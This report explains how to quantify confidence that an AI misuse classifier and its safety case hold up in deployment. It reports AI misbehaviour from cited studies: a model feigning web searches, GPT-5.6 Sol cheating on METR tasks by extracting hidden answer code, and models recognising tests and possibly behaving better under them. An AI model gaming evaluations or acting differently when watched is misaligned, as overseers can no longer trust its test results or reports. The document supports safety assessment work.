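Real attackers may have more time than the testers, or methods that nobody had thought of at the time of the test. Let s be the true miss rate in deployment divided by the true miss rate in testing. If s could be as high as 2, the true miss rate in testing must be at most 5% to keep the rate in deployment at or below 10%. After 40 blocked attacks, the posterior probability that it is at most 5% is 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or 0.88. The table gives the same calculation for other values of s, again assuming independent attacks and a uniform prior.

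| Deployed miss rate, relative to tested | Highest acceptable tested rate | Probability after 40 blocked attacks | Blocked attacks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 0.987 | 28 |
| 2 times | 5% | 0.878 | 58 |
| 5 times | 2% | 0.563 | 148 |
| 21 times | 0.48% | 0.178 | 627 |

More attacks by similar testers can offset a given allowance, but they can't establish which row applies. The probability of the test results depends only on the tested miss rate, so if the developer's prior treats s as independent of that rate, Bayes' rule leaves the distribution for s unchanged.

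Suppose the developer assigns probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% to s being 1, 2 and 5. After 40 blocked attacks, the probability of meeting the limit in deployment is 0.92. If the developer then ran thousands more attacks and found a tested miss rate of 3%, the deployed rate, which is s times the tested rate, would be 3%, 6% or 15%. The probability of meeting the limit would then be 0.90, and more runs would not change it.

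Kaur makes the same point without any probabilities for s. A classifier might fail on every request in a language that nearly all real attackers use but testers never do. Any number of clean tests would then be consistent with a deployed miss rate close to 100%, so clean tests put no upper bound on that rate unless the developer also assumes something about how testing relates to deployment.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity between prompts within a benchmark was 0.18 to 0.19, depending on the measure, but only about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Because the queries came from ordinary users, this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

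### How far off forecasts have been

OpenAI has measured the gap between tests and deployment for milder kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader with fixed instructions counted the bad replies to forecast how often they would occur in deployment. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model to compare each forecast with the outcome. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases.

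Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its real conversations in the simulated environment. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the environment. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A tester who attacks a chatbot through a special research interface could have the same problem, even if the attacks are realistic.

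Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were closer for eight of the eleven kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Using old conversations also made the forecasts worse. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent conversations.

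For the worked example, these results suggest an allowance of at least two and perhaps five. Williams and colleagues sampled real conversations with ordinary users, who don't change their questions to defeat a safeguard. Forty attacks by hired experts are probably a poorer guide to what determined attackers will do.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A failure rate that seems tolerable for one request can make failure almost certain over many. If one request in a million produces a harmful answer and users send a million requests a day, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% in a day and 99.9% in a week. A test of 40 runs, or even 4,000, would be unlikely to reveal such a rate.

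In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from requests that come close to producing harmful behaviour in testing but don't produce it. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal a thousand times and then a harmful answer. The *elicitation probability* of a request is the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Repeating a request gives little information about other requests, but it's a good way to measure this probability.

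Among more requests, the highest elicitation probability tends to be higher. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the score exceeded by one request in n should follow a straight line for large n:

ψ(n) ≈ A + B ln n

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment. On this line, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p for the worst request by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The factor is then 4/6, or two-thirds. Applying it again for each further tenfold increase gives about 1 in 460 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

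The forecasts also give the total risk, the chance that at least one of n requests produces the harmful answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single request is likely to succeed.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the results.

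The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. When that probability is tiny, as it often is, an error of this size may make little practical difference. A smaller test used a more realistic measure, whether sampled answers contained a key term from the instructions, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

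The method assumes that deployed requests come from the same source as the tested ones, so it can extrapolate to a larger number of attacks but not to more skilled attackers. Jones and colleagues did not test it on people who adapt their requests to the model. Their smallest samples contained 100 requests. With only 40 attacks, the ten highest scores would be a quarter of the data, which is too large a share to represent an extreme tail.

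#### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

Measuring tiny elicitation probabilities by repetition takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and reweight the answers to match the original model, as described earlier for targeted attacks. On five small open models, this method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

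They also found that harmless-looking rewording can change the risk enormously. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. One of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, raised that chance to 19%. A tester who tries only one version of each request can therefore badly misjudge the risk.

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen requests, with good results. Their test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, and a random split of reworded questions usually puts versions of the same question in both sets. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

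*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that uses only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. The method tries random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates variations whose results are at least as severe, and repeats. If each step keeps a tenth of the prompts, three steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

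With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often twelve models produce extremely long answers and how often ten of those models repeat themselves endlessly. But the prompts are strings of word fragments that a program derives from random numbers, and the researchers caution that the probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of what users will see.

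### When the scoring rule decides the result

What a tester counts as a success can change the result far more than sampling error does. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

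| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The interval for the standard rule doesn't contain either of the other estimates. It covers uncertainty about the model's performance under that scoring rule, but not uncertainty about the rule itself. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Discarding the disputed runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

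In the worked example, a single disputed attack can change the decision. Suppose the classifier blocked one exchange only after the chatbot had shown half of a dangerous answer. If this counts as a block, a threshold of 0.1 has no misses and a probability of 0.987. If it counts as a miss, the probability is 0.926 and the threshold fails at 95% confidence.

The developer can prevent most such disputes by writing the rule down before testing, with examples of borderline cases, and having two experts score each exchange independently. If a dispute remains, it's better to report the results under both readings than to average them, since the decision-maker may have a clear view of which harm matters.

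### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test, and telling them apart is often easy. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

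Identifying a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI figures that illustrate the difference. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

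Researchers can't yet reliably tell from a model's internal activity whether it takes a prompt for a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal signal in six open models that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance, but the signal barely correlated with whether a model mentioned testing. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a special symbol when it took a prompt for a test, then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. None of the existing methods predicted it reliably, even in this deliberately easy case.

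Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own values bias their answers. In one task, adding a note that the exercise was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias, and almost all the models mentioned testing more often. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found that adding or removing thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions.

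Other experiments found much smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues describe one from 2026 in which the same kind of editing changed the answers of open reasoning models only slightly, if at all. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only a weak connection between detecting a test and acting differently, though it studied behaviour in depth on a single model. It's reasonable to conclude that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is, but that evaluators have to measure the size of the effect for each model and task.

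Suppose, as a worst case, that a model recognises a share r of the tests and never misbehaves in those. Its real failure rate is 1/(1 − r) times the tested one. With AISI's recognition rate of 45.5% for Opus 4.6, the factor is 1.8, and the probability that the real rate is at most 10% after 40 clean runs falls from 0.987 to 0.90. With a recognition rate of 98.9%, the factor is 91 and the probability is 0.04. More tests of the same kind would face the same problem. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it recognises a test, extra results mainly give more information about that strategy.

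This matters most in tests of a model's own conduct, such as OpenAI's simulations of whether Astra would attack security infrastructure. It matters less for a misuse classifier, which only scores text, although the chatbot behind it may write more guarded answers for a tester than for a real attacker. The most promising remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. On three measures of test recognition, the simulated deployments by Williams and colleagues were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations. But a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million, so developers still need artificial tests for the rarest and worst cases.

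Heidari and colleagues report that an outside organisation declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. The organisation decided that no allowance for this would be enough.

### Wider model, margin or stated assumption

The developer can allow for these doubts by widening the statistical model, adding a margin to the risk limit, or stating an assumption and defending it with other evidence.

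Adding an unknown to the model works best if the runs contain information about it. The runs contain information about differences between testers, for example, because the results show which tester made each successful attack. They contain none about s, the ratio between deployed and tested miss rates, so the posterior for s is just the prior. Including s still makes the final probability account for that uncertainty, but a reader could easily mistake the developer's opinion about s for a result of the test.

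A margin is simpler to apply and check. A decision-maker who wants to allow for attackers twice as successful as the testers can require a tested miss rate of 5% instead of 10%. The EU code's safety margin serves the same purpose. When there is a record of past errors, such as those in OpenAI's forecasts, the size of the margin should be based on it.

Margins add up quickly, however. If the effective sample size is 18 and the miss rate doubles in deployment, the probability for a threshold of 0.1 falls to about 0.62. A developer who adds a cautious margin for every doubt will soon be unable to approve anything, and no reasonable margin covers an attack method that defeats the classifier completely.

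The third response is to write down a claim such as "real attackers will succeed at most twice as often as our testers". A reviewer can challenge the claim, and the developer can look for evidence beyond the 40 runs. For example, the developer could invite outside experts with different backgrounds, or offer the public a reward for successful attacks, and compare their success rate with the original testers'.

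The final probability has to account for doubt about the assumption. If the decision-maker is 90% sure that the assumption is true, and this doubt is unrelated to the test results, the 0.88 from 40 blocked attacks supports a probability of only 0.9 × 0.88, or 0.79, without further assumptions about what happens if it is false. No number of blocked attacks could raise that figure above 0.90. If better evidence made the decision-maker 98% sure, 67 blocked attacks would raise the final probability to 0.95. In the worked example, the developer would do best to model the differences between testers, use a margin of at least two for better attackers, and leave test recognition and entirely new attack methods as stated assumptions, because any number for those would be a guess.

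## Carrying the uncertainty into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the format's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. According to the statistics in the worked example, a threshold of 0.1 has a 0.987 probability of keeping the miss rate within 10%. The decision to release also rests on assumptions that the statistics don't test, and a safety case sets these out so that a reviewer can question each one.

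### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a system. Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence or smaller claims to the larger claim they support.

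The top claim in the worked example is that, at a threshold of 0.1, the classifier will let through at most 10% of serious attacks after release. The argument divides it into four sub-claims:

1. If attacks like those in the test continued indefinitely, at most 10% would get through.
2. Real attacks are like those in the test.
3. The experts labelled every result correctly.
4. The released system is the same as the tested one.

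Finding no misses in 40 is evidence for only the first sub-claim. The developer might support the third with labels from a second expert, and the fourth with a record of the model and classifier versions. The argument also needs a side-claim that the four sub-claims together are enough to establish the top one. Writing down the side-claim lets the reviewer challenge it, for example by arguing that the limit should apply to each attacker rather than each attack.

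A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would weaken part of the case. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a published attack that gets past the classifier most of the time. An *undermining* defeater is a doubt about the quality of the evidence, such as the possibility that the person who labelled the answers knew too little chemistry to recognise a dangerous one. An *undercutting* defeater is a doubt about the step from evidence to claim. For example, if the experts wrote all their attacks in English and many real attackers don't, the count is accurate but supports the claim much less than it seemed to.

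### Two ways to write the claim

"The classifier missed no attacks" is a claim about the past. A reviewer can check it against the logs but do nothing more with it. It would be equally true after three attacks or 40, and readers must work out for themselves what to expect from the next one. A busy executive may well take it to mean that the miss rate is zero.

The alternative is "The miss rate is at most 10%, with probability 0.987, assuming a uniform prior and independent attacks from one unchanging source." The reviewer can compare that probability with the required 95% and recalculate it using the sceptical prior (0.963) or counting one disputed block as a miss (0.926).

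Later evidence can also count against the second claim. If 20 of the next 100 attacks get through, some part of that claim was wrong, but it will still be true that the classifier missed none of the first 40.

### Probability inside the claim and confidence in the argument

The 0.987 is part of the claim, and its calculation takes the assumptions as given. Confidence in the argument is the separate probability that those assumptions hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare it to confidence in a weather forecaster, whose past record shows how far to trust the forecast for tomorrow.

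A third option, common in older industries, is to follow a standard that specifies how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues mention ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, but find no equivalent for frontier AI. The developer therefore has to justify how much assurance work it did, as well as the results.

The same test results can support a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker one with high confidence. After 40 clean attacks, the probability that the risk is below 10% is 0.987, but the probability that it is below 5% is only 0.878. A developer who chooses the claim after the test can always find one that passes, which is another reason to fix the risk limit before testing.

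### Assurance 2.0 and the rules for combining doubts

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The developer first builds the positive case, in which every step is logically valid and the evidence is strong enough to treat the lowest claims as true. Other people, including some from outside the company, then search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts, and someone has to judge whether they are acceptable.

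An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks and every claim above that one unsupported, however high the numerical confidence is elsewhere. In the worked example, the 0.987 doesn't resolve the objection about English-only attacks, so the developer has to test other languages, change the system, or persuade the decision-maker to accept the gap as a residual risk.

Only then does the method combine probabilities. If d₁ to dₙ are the doubts about the n components of an argument, the sum-of-doubts rule is

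confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + … + dₙ)

and the product rule is

confidence = (1 − d₁) × … × (1 − dₙ)

The sum rule gives a lower bound whether or not the doubts are independent, because the chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. The sum is exact only when no two components can fail together, although the paper describes it as exact when the doubts are independent. The product rule requires the doubts to be independent.

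Their example is a claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The claim rests on seven components, which are the evidence for each of the three steps, a side-claim about each step's evidence, and a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay. With invented confidences between 0.6 and 0.9, the product rule gives 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum rule gives a bound of zero.

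To reach 95% confidence overall with seven equally certain components, each component needs about 99.3% under either rule. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, since one component is a forecast of whether executives would shut down a product that earns money. The seven components are only a fragment of a full case, and with 50 components, each would need 99.9%.

They also tried to make such judgements reproducible with a Delphi process that used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, in place of human experts. The panel's estimates of the probability that a defeater held were 62% to 73% for seven of eight defeaters from a published cyber safety case, and 19% for the eighth. The estimates varied little when they repeated the process, but copies of one model probably share its errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence of accuracy. The panel was better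 calibrated than human forecasters on Metaculus on 100 general forecasting questions, but such questions are a poor test of judgements about safety arguments.

### The four doubts in the worked example

Suppose the developer and an outside reviewer agree on the figures below. The calculation gives the first, and the other three are judgements.

| Sub-claim | Doubt | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
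| At most 10% of attacks like these get through | 0.013 | More attacks |
| Real attacks are like those in the test | 0.05 | Testers with different backgrounds, a public bounty |
| The labels are correct | 0.02 | A second expert's labels |
| The system is unchanged | 0.03 | Version records, a retest after changes |

The doubts add up to 0.113, so the sum rule gives a confidence of at least 0.887. The product rule gives

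0.987 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.891

The two rules nearly agree because the doubts are small. The probability that all four sub-claims hold cannot exceed 0.95, the probability of the weakest sub-claim, even if the doubts overlap as much as possible.

More runs reduce only the first doubt. Another 40 attacks would take 80 expert-days and, if all were blocked, would cut this doubt from 0.013 to 0.0002, raising the sum-rule bound from 0.887 to 0.900. Further attacks could not raise the bound above 0.900 (the limit under the product rule is 0.903). To reach 95% with the present 40 attacks, the developer would have to reduce the other three doubts from a total of 0.10 to 0.037.

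Reducing the other doubts can raise the bound much more per expert-day. If a second expert could check the labels in two days and halve the doubt about them, the bound would rise by 0.01. That is about 30 times the gain per expert-day from running another 40 attacks.

A different kind of evidence can also reduce the largest doubt. Suppose the developer offers the public a reward for successful attacks, and nobody claims it. Say this had a 90% chance of happening if the experts' attacks were representative and a 30% chance if they weren't. By Bayes' rule, the doubt falls to

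(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.017

and the sum-rule bound rises to 0.920. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why evidence helps most when it would have been surprising if the claim were false.

Barrett and colleagues propose a score for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. The score is a weighted sum of the probability that the defeater holds and the confidence gained by refuting it, divided by the weighted effort. In their example, with all weights at 1, a defeater with probability 0.75, gain 0.08 and effort 0.6 scores 1.38. But with the same effort, a defeater with probability 0.9 would score 1.5 even if refuting it added no confidence. They recommend checking how sensitive the order is to the weights. For the worked example, comparing the expected reduction in doubt per expert-day is simpler.

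Both combination rules treat the top claim as false whenever a sub-claim fails. That is too pessimistic, since one wrong label wouldn't necessarily put the true miss rate above 10%. If the top claim were still true in half of the cases where a sub-claim fails, the confidence would be about 0.946 instead of 0.891. Without evidence for that fraction, the developer should treat 0.887 as a floor.

### Counting each doubt once

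The easiest mistake is to count the same doubt twice, once in the posterior and once in the argument. Suppose the developer has already allowed for real attackers succeeding twice as often as the testers. The sampling doubt is then 0.122 instead of 0.013, and the doubt about whether the tested attacks are representative should cover only attackers who do better than that. If this second doubt stays at 0.05, the developer has counted moderately better attackers twice. Similarly, if the statistical model already allows for similarity between attacks by the same tester, the argument should not add doubt for it again.

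Counting favourable evidence twice is worse, because it makes the system look safer. A developer might include the 80 attacks on the earlier model in its prior, then cite the same 80 attacks as evidence that the change of model doesn't matter. The prior already assumes that the two models are alike, so the old results can't also independently support that assumption.

A doubt can also go uncounted if the statisticians leave it to the safety case writers and the writers assume that the statistics cover it. A simple register prevents all three errors by listing each doubt once, with its size, who estimated it, and whether it enters through the prior, the statistical model, a margin or the argument.

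### From missed attacks to harm

A limit on missed attacks is not a limit on harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could argue from the first to the second for attackers with little expertise and less than $30,000. Its top claim is that the safeguarded AI assistant doesn't raise expected harm by more than a set amount.

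To gather evidence, the developer first pays a group of people, called a red team, to attack the system. They try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of a real attempt. The developer plots the number of requests each person gets answered against the time they spend evading the safeguards. A separate test measures how long it takes to get round an account ban, and the developer adds that time to each person's total for every ban they would have received.

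An "uplift model" then converts the delay into harm. Let p(t) be the probability that an attacker who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of how long attackers persist. If there are a attempts a year and a success causes damage D on average, the annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Experts estimate p(t) for an assistant without safeguards. The developer then shifts this curve to later times. If an unprotected assistant would answer Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes a total time E(r), then

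p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafe(r/Q)

For example, an attacker who needs 30 answers and can use three a day would finish in ten days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after 70 days, when many attackers will have given up. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant to get the uplift.

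#### Carrying parameter uncertainty through the model

Nearly every input to this model is uncertain. Clymer and colleagues deal with this mainly by choosing cautious values. A fuller method is to give each input a distribution, draw a value from each, calculate the harm, and repeat thousands of times. The share of results above the harm limit estimates the probability of exceeding it. The developer should draw related inputs jointly, since skilled attackers may both evade safeguards faster and persist for longer.

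A model simple enough to solve exactly shows the effect. Suppose 20 attackers a year each make up to ten independent attacks at a threshold of 0.1. If any of an attacker's attacks gets through, there is a 5% chance of a serious incident, and without the chatbot there would be none. For a miss rate θ, the expected number of incidents a year is

20 × 0.05 × [1 − (1 − θ)¹⁰]

With the observed miss rate of zero, the expected number of attackers who get through is zero. Averaging over the posterior, Beta(1, 41), gives each attacker a 20% chance of getting through, and the expected number is 0.20 a year. If the limit is 0.6 a year, the probability that the true rate exceeds it is 2.3%, so the system passes at 95% confidence.

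But the number of attackers is a guess. If it is equally likely to be 5 or 35, the average is still 20, so the expected number of incidents is still 0.20. The probability of exceeding the limit, however, rises to 8.9%, and the system fails, which a developer who reported only the expected number of incidents would miss.

Using a cautious value for every input causes the opposite problem. With 35 attackers and a miss rate of 7.0%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% credible interval, the model gives 0.91 incidents a year. Only 2.5% of draws would exceed that figure, so the developer has in effect required 97.5% confidence without deciding to. The effect grows with the number of uncertain inputs. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

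#### What the example case depends on

They call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think such a model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution where a safety case is sensitive to its details. They consider several of its assumptions false, although a developer can make each one conservative. Much of the evidence in the case is expert assessment, including the evidence that the harmful requests are representative and that the parameters are conservative.

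The case also relies on a promise to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which someone suddenly publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request answered. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer would have to repeat the simulation over the whole range of plausible parameters. The argument fails for harms that need only a few answers or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

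### Objections to numerical confidence

Many safety engineers distrust figures like 0.887. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that advocates of methods for quantifying confidence usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods gave implausible results. In separate interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. Some doubted that qualitative evidence could be reduced to a single number.

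The combination rules also have the perverse effect of lowering total confidence when a developer is more thorough, because each extra sub-claim adds some doubt. A developer who merged the last three sub-claims of the worked example into "the test was adequate", and casually gave it a doubt of 0.05, would report a confidence of 0.937 instead of 0.887 for the same system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Graydon and Holloway's criticism shouldn't apply to Assurance 2.0, because it calculates probabilities conservatively and only for arguments that have already passed a logical review. But they concede that the absolute figures mean little, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or decide where to do more work. They also allow manual adjustments to offset the penalty for thoroughness, but these bring back the subjectivity that the calculations were meant to control.

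The worked example's figure of 0.887 is no more accurate than the judgements behind it, and nobody should treat it as measurably different from 0.90. The conclusion that the case falls short of 95% is more reliable, because it holds unless the three judged doubts together are little more than a third as large as estimated. The conclusion that more attacks would hardly help is also more reliable than the figure itself. Without the numbers, the developer might well have spent another 80 expert-days on attacks.

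Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late, with tests of a finished model. This objection would apply even if the numbers were perfect. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the safety argument. A case that amounts to "we tested it and found nothing" could become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. The four sub-claims in the worked example don't cover how the developer trained the classifier or why it should recognise new kinds of attack. Evidence on those points might also do more than further tests to reduce the doubt about whether the tested attacks are representative.

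OpenAI has since proposed starting earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment. They include tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work has to stop.

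By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. This partly answers the complaint about late safety cases, though a review at each stage is still some way from the continuous record that Feakins and colleagues want.

Another worry is that a safety case can now look good even if nobody understands the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) blame the pressure to release quickly and the growing use of AI to write safety cases. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on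 real decision-makers.

A decision-maker in the worked example should be able to predict how relabelling one attack would change the 0.987, and explain why 40 more attacks would barely change the 0.887. Someone who can't do either isn't ready to approve the release, even if both figures are correct.

### What to record and what reopens the case

The safety case should contain everything a reviewer needs to repeat the decision:

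- the exact claim, risk limit and required confidence, with the date on which the decision-maker fixed them;
- all 40 scores and labels, including disputed or discarded attacks;
- the prior and the statistical model;
- the register of doubts, and every defeater with its resolution;
- the versions of the model, classifier and threshold;
- the events that will reopen the case, and who must act on them.

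The summary for executives should state the doubt as well as the confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite medical research in which patients accepted a drug more readily when told it had a 90% chance of no side effects than when told it had a 10% chance of side effects. "Up to an 11% chance that this argument fails" is therefore a safer headline than "89% confidence".

The last item on the list matters because the safety case can go out of date as soon as the system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, as its title indicates, addresses how to update confidence while a system is running. For a safeguard with yes-or-no results, the Beta posterior can already be updated with new data.

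#### Monitoring data

Suppose that after release, analysts identify 60 serious attacks in the traffic, three of which got through. If the developer is willing to pool all 60 with the 40 expert attacks, the posterior becomes Beta(4, 98) and the probability of meeting the limit rises slightly to 0.993.

This probability may be too high, because a missed attack raises no alarm and analysts are therefore more likely to overlook it than a blocked one. If they found only half of the misses, the true count is six, the posterior is Beta(7, 98), and the probability falls to 0.905. Before using live traffic to raise confidence, the developer should estimate what fraction of misses its monitoring catches, for example by sending its own attacks through the live system. A run of detected misses can justify reopening the safety case without this estimate, because undetected ones would only make the result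 worse.

#### A new model version

A new version makes the fourth sub-claim false, so the 0.03 doubt assigned to it no longer applies. The argument doesn't support the new system until the developer retests it or shows that the change can't affect the result. Lee and colleagues point out that a company building on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, and may not even be notified. Such a company needs a contract that guarantees notice, or a small set of fixed attacks that it runs every day to detect changes, though these attacks can't replace a new test.

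#### A new attack

One successful new attack shouldn't be counted in the posterior as an ordinary miss, because other attackers can copy the method once it is public. Counting it that way would give one miss in 41 and lower the probability that the miss rate is below the 10% limit from 0.987 to 0.932. But if the method always works and more than 10% of attacks use it, the miss rate is above the limit regardless of the other 40 results. The new method is a rebutting defeater, and the top claim is unsupported until the developer blocks the method and tests variations of it.

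For this reason, Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release, with access to the same websites and black markets as real attackers. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguard or restrict access. The developer in the worked example should also decide before release what it will do during that month. It could lower the threshold below 0.1 only if the new attack's scores show that this would stop the attack, and doing so would cause more false blocks.
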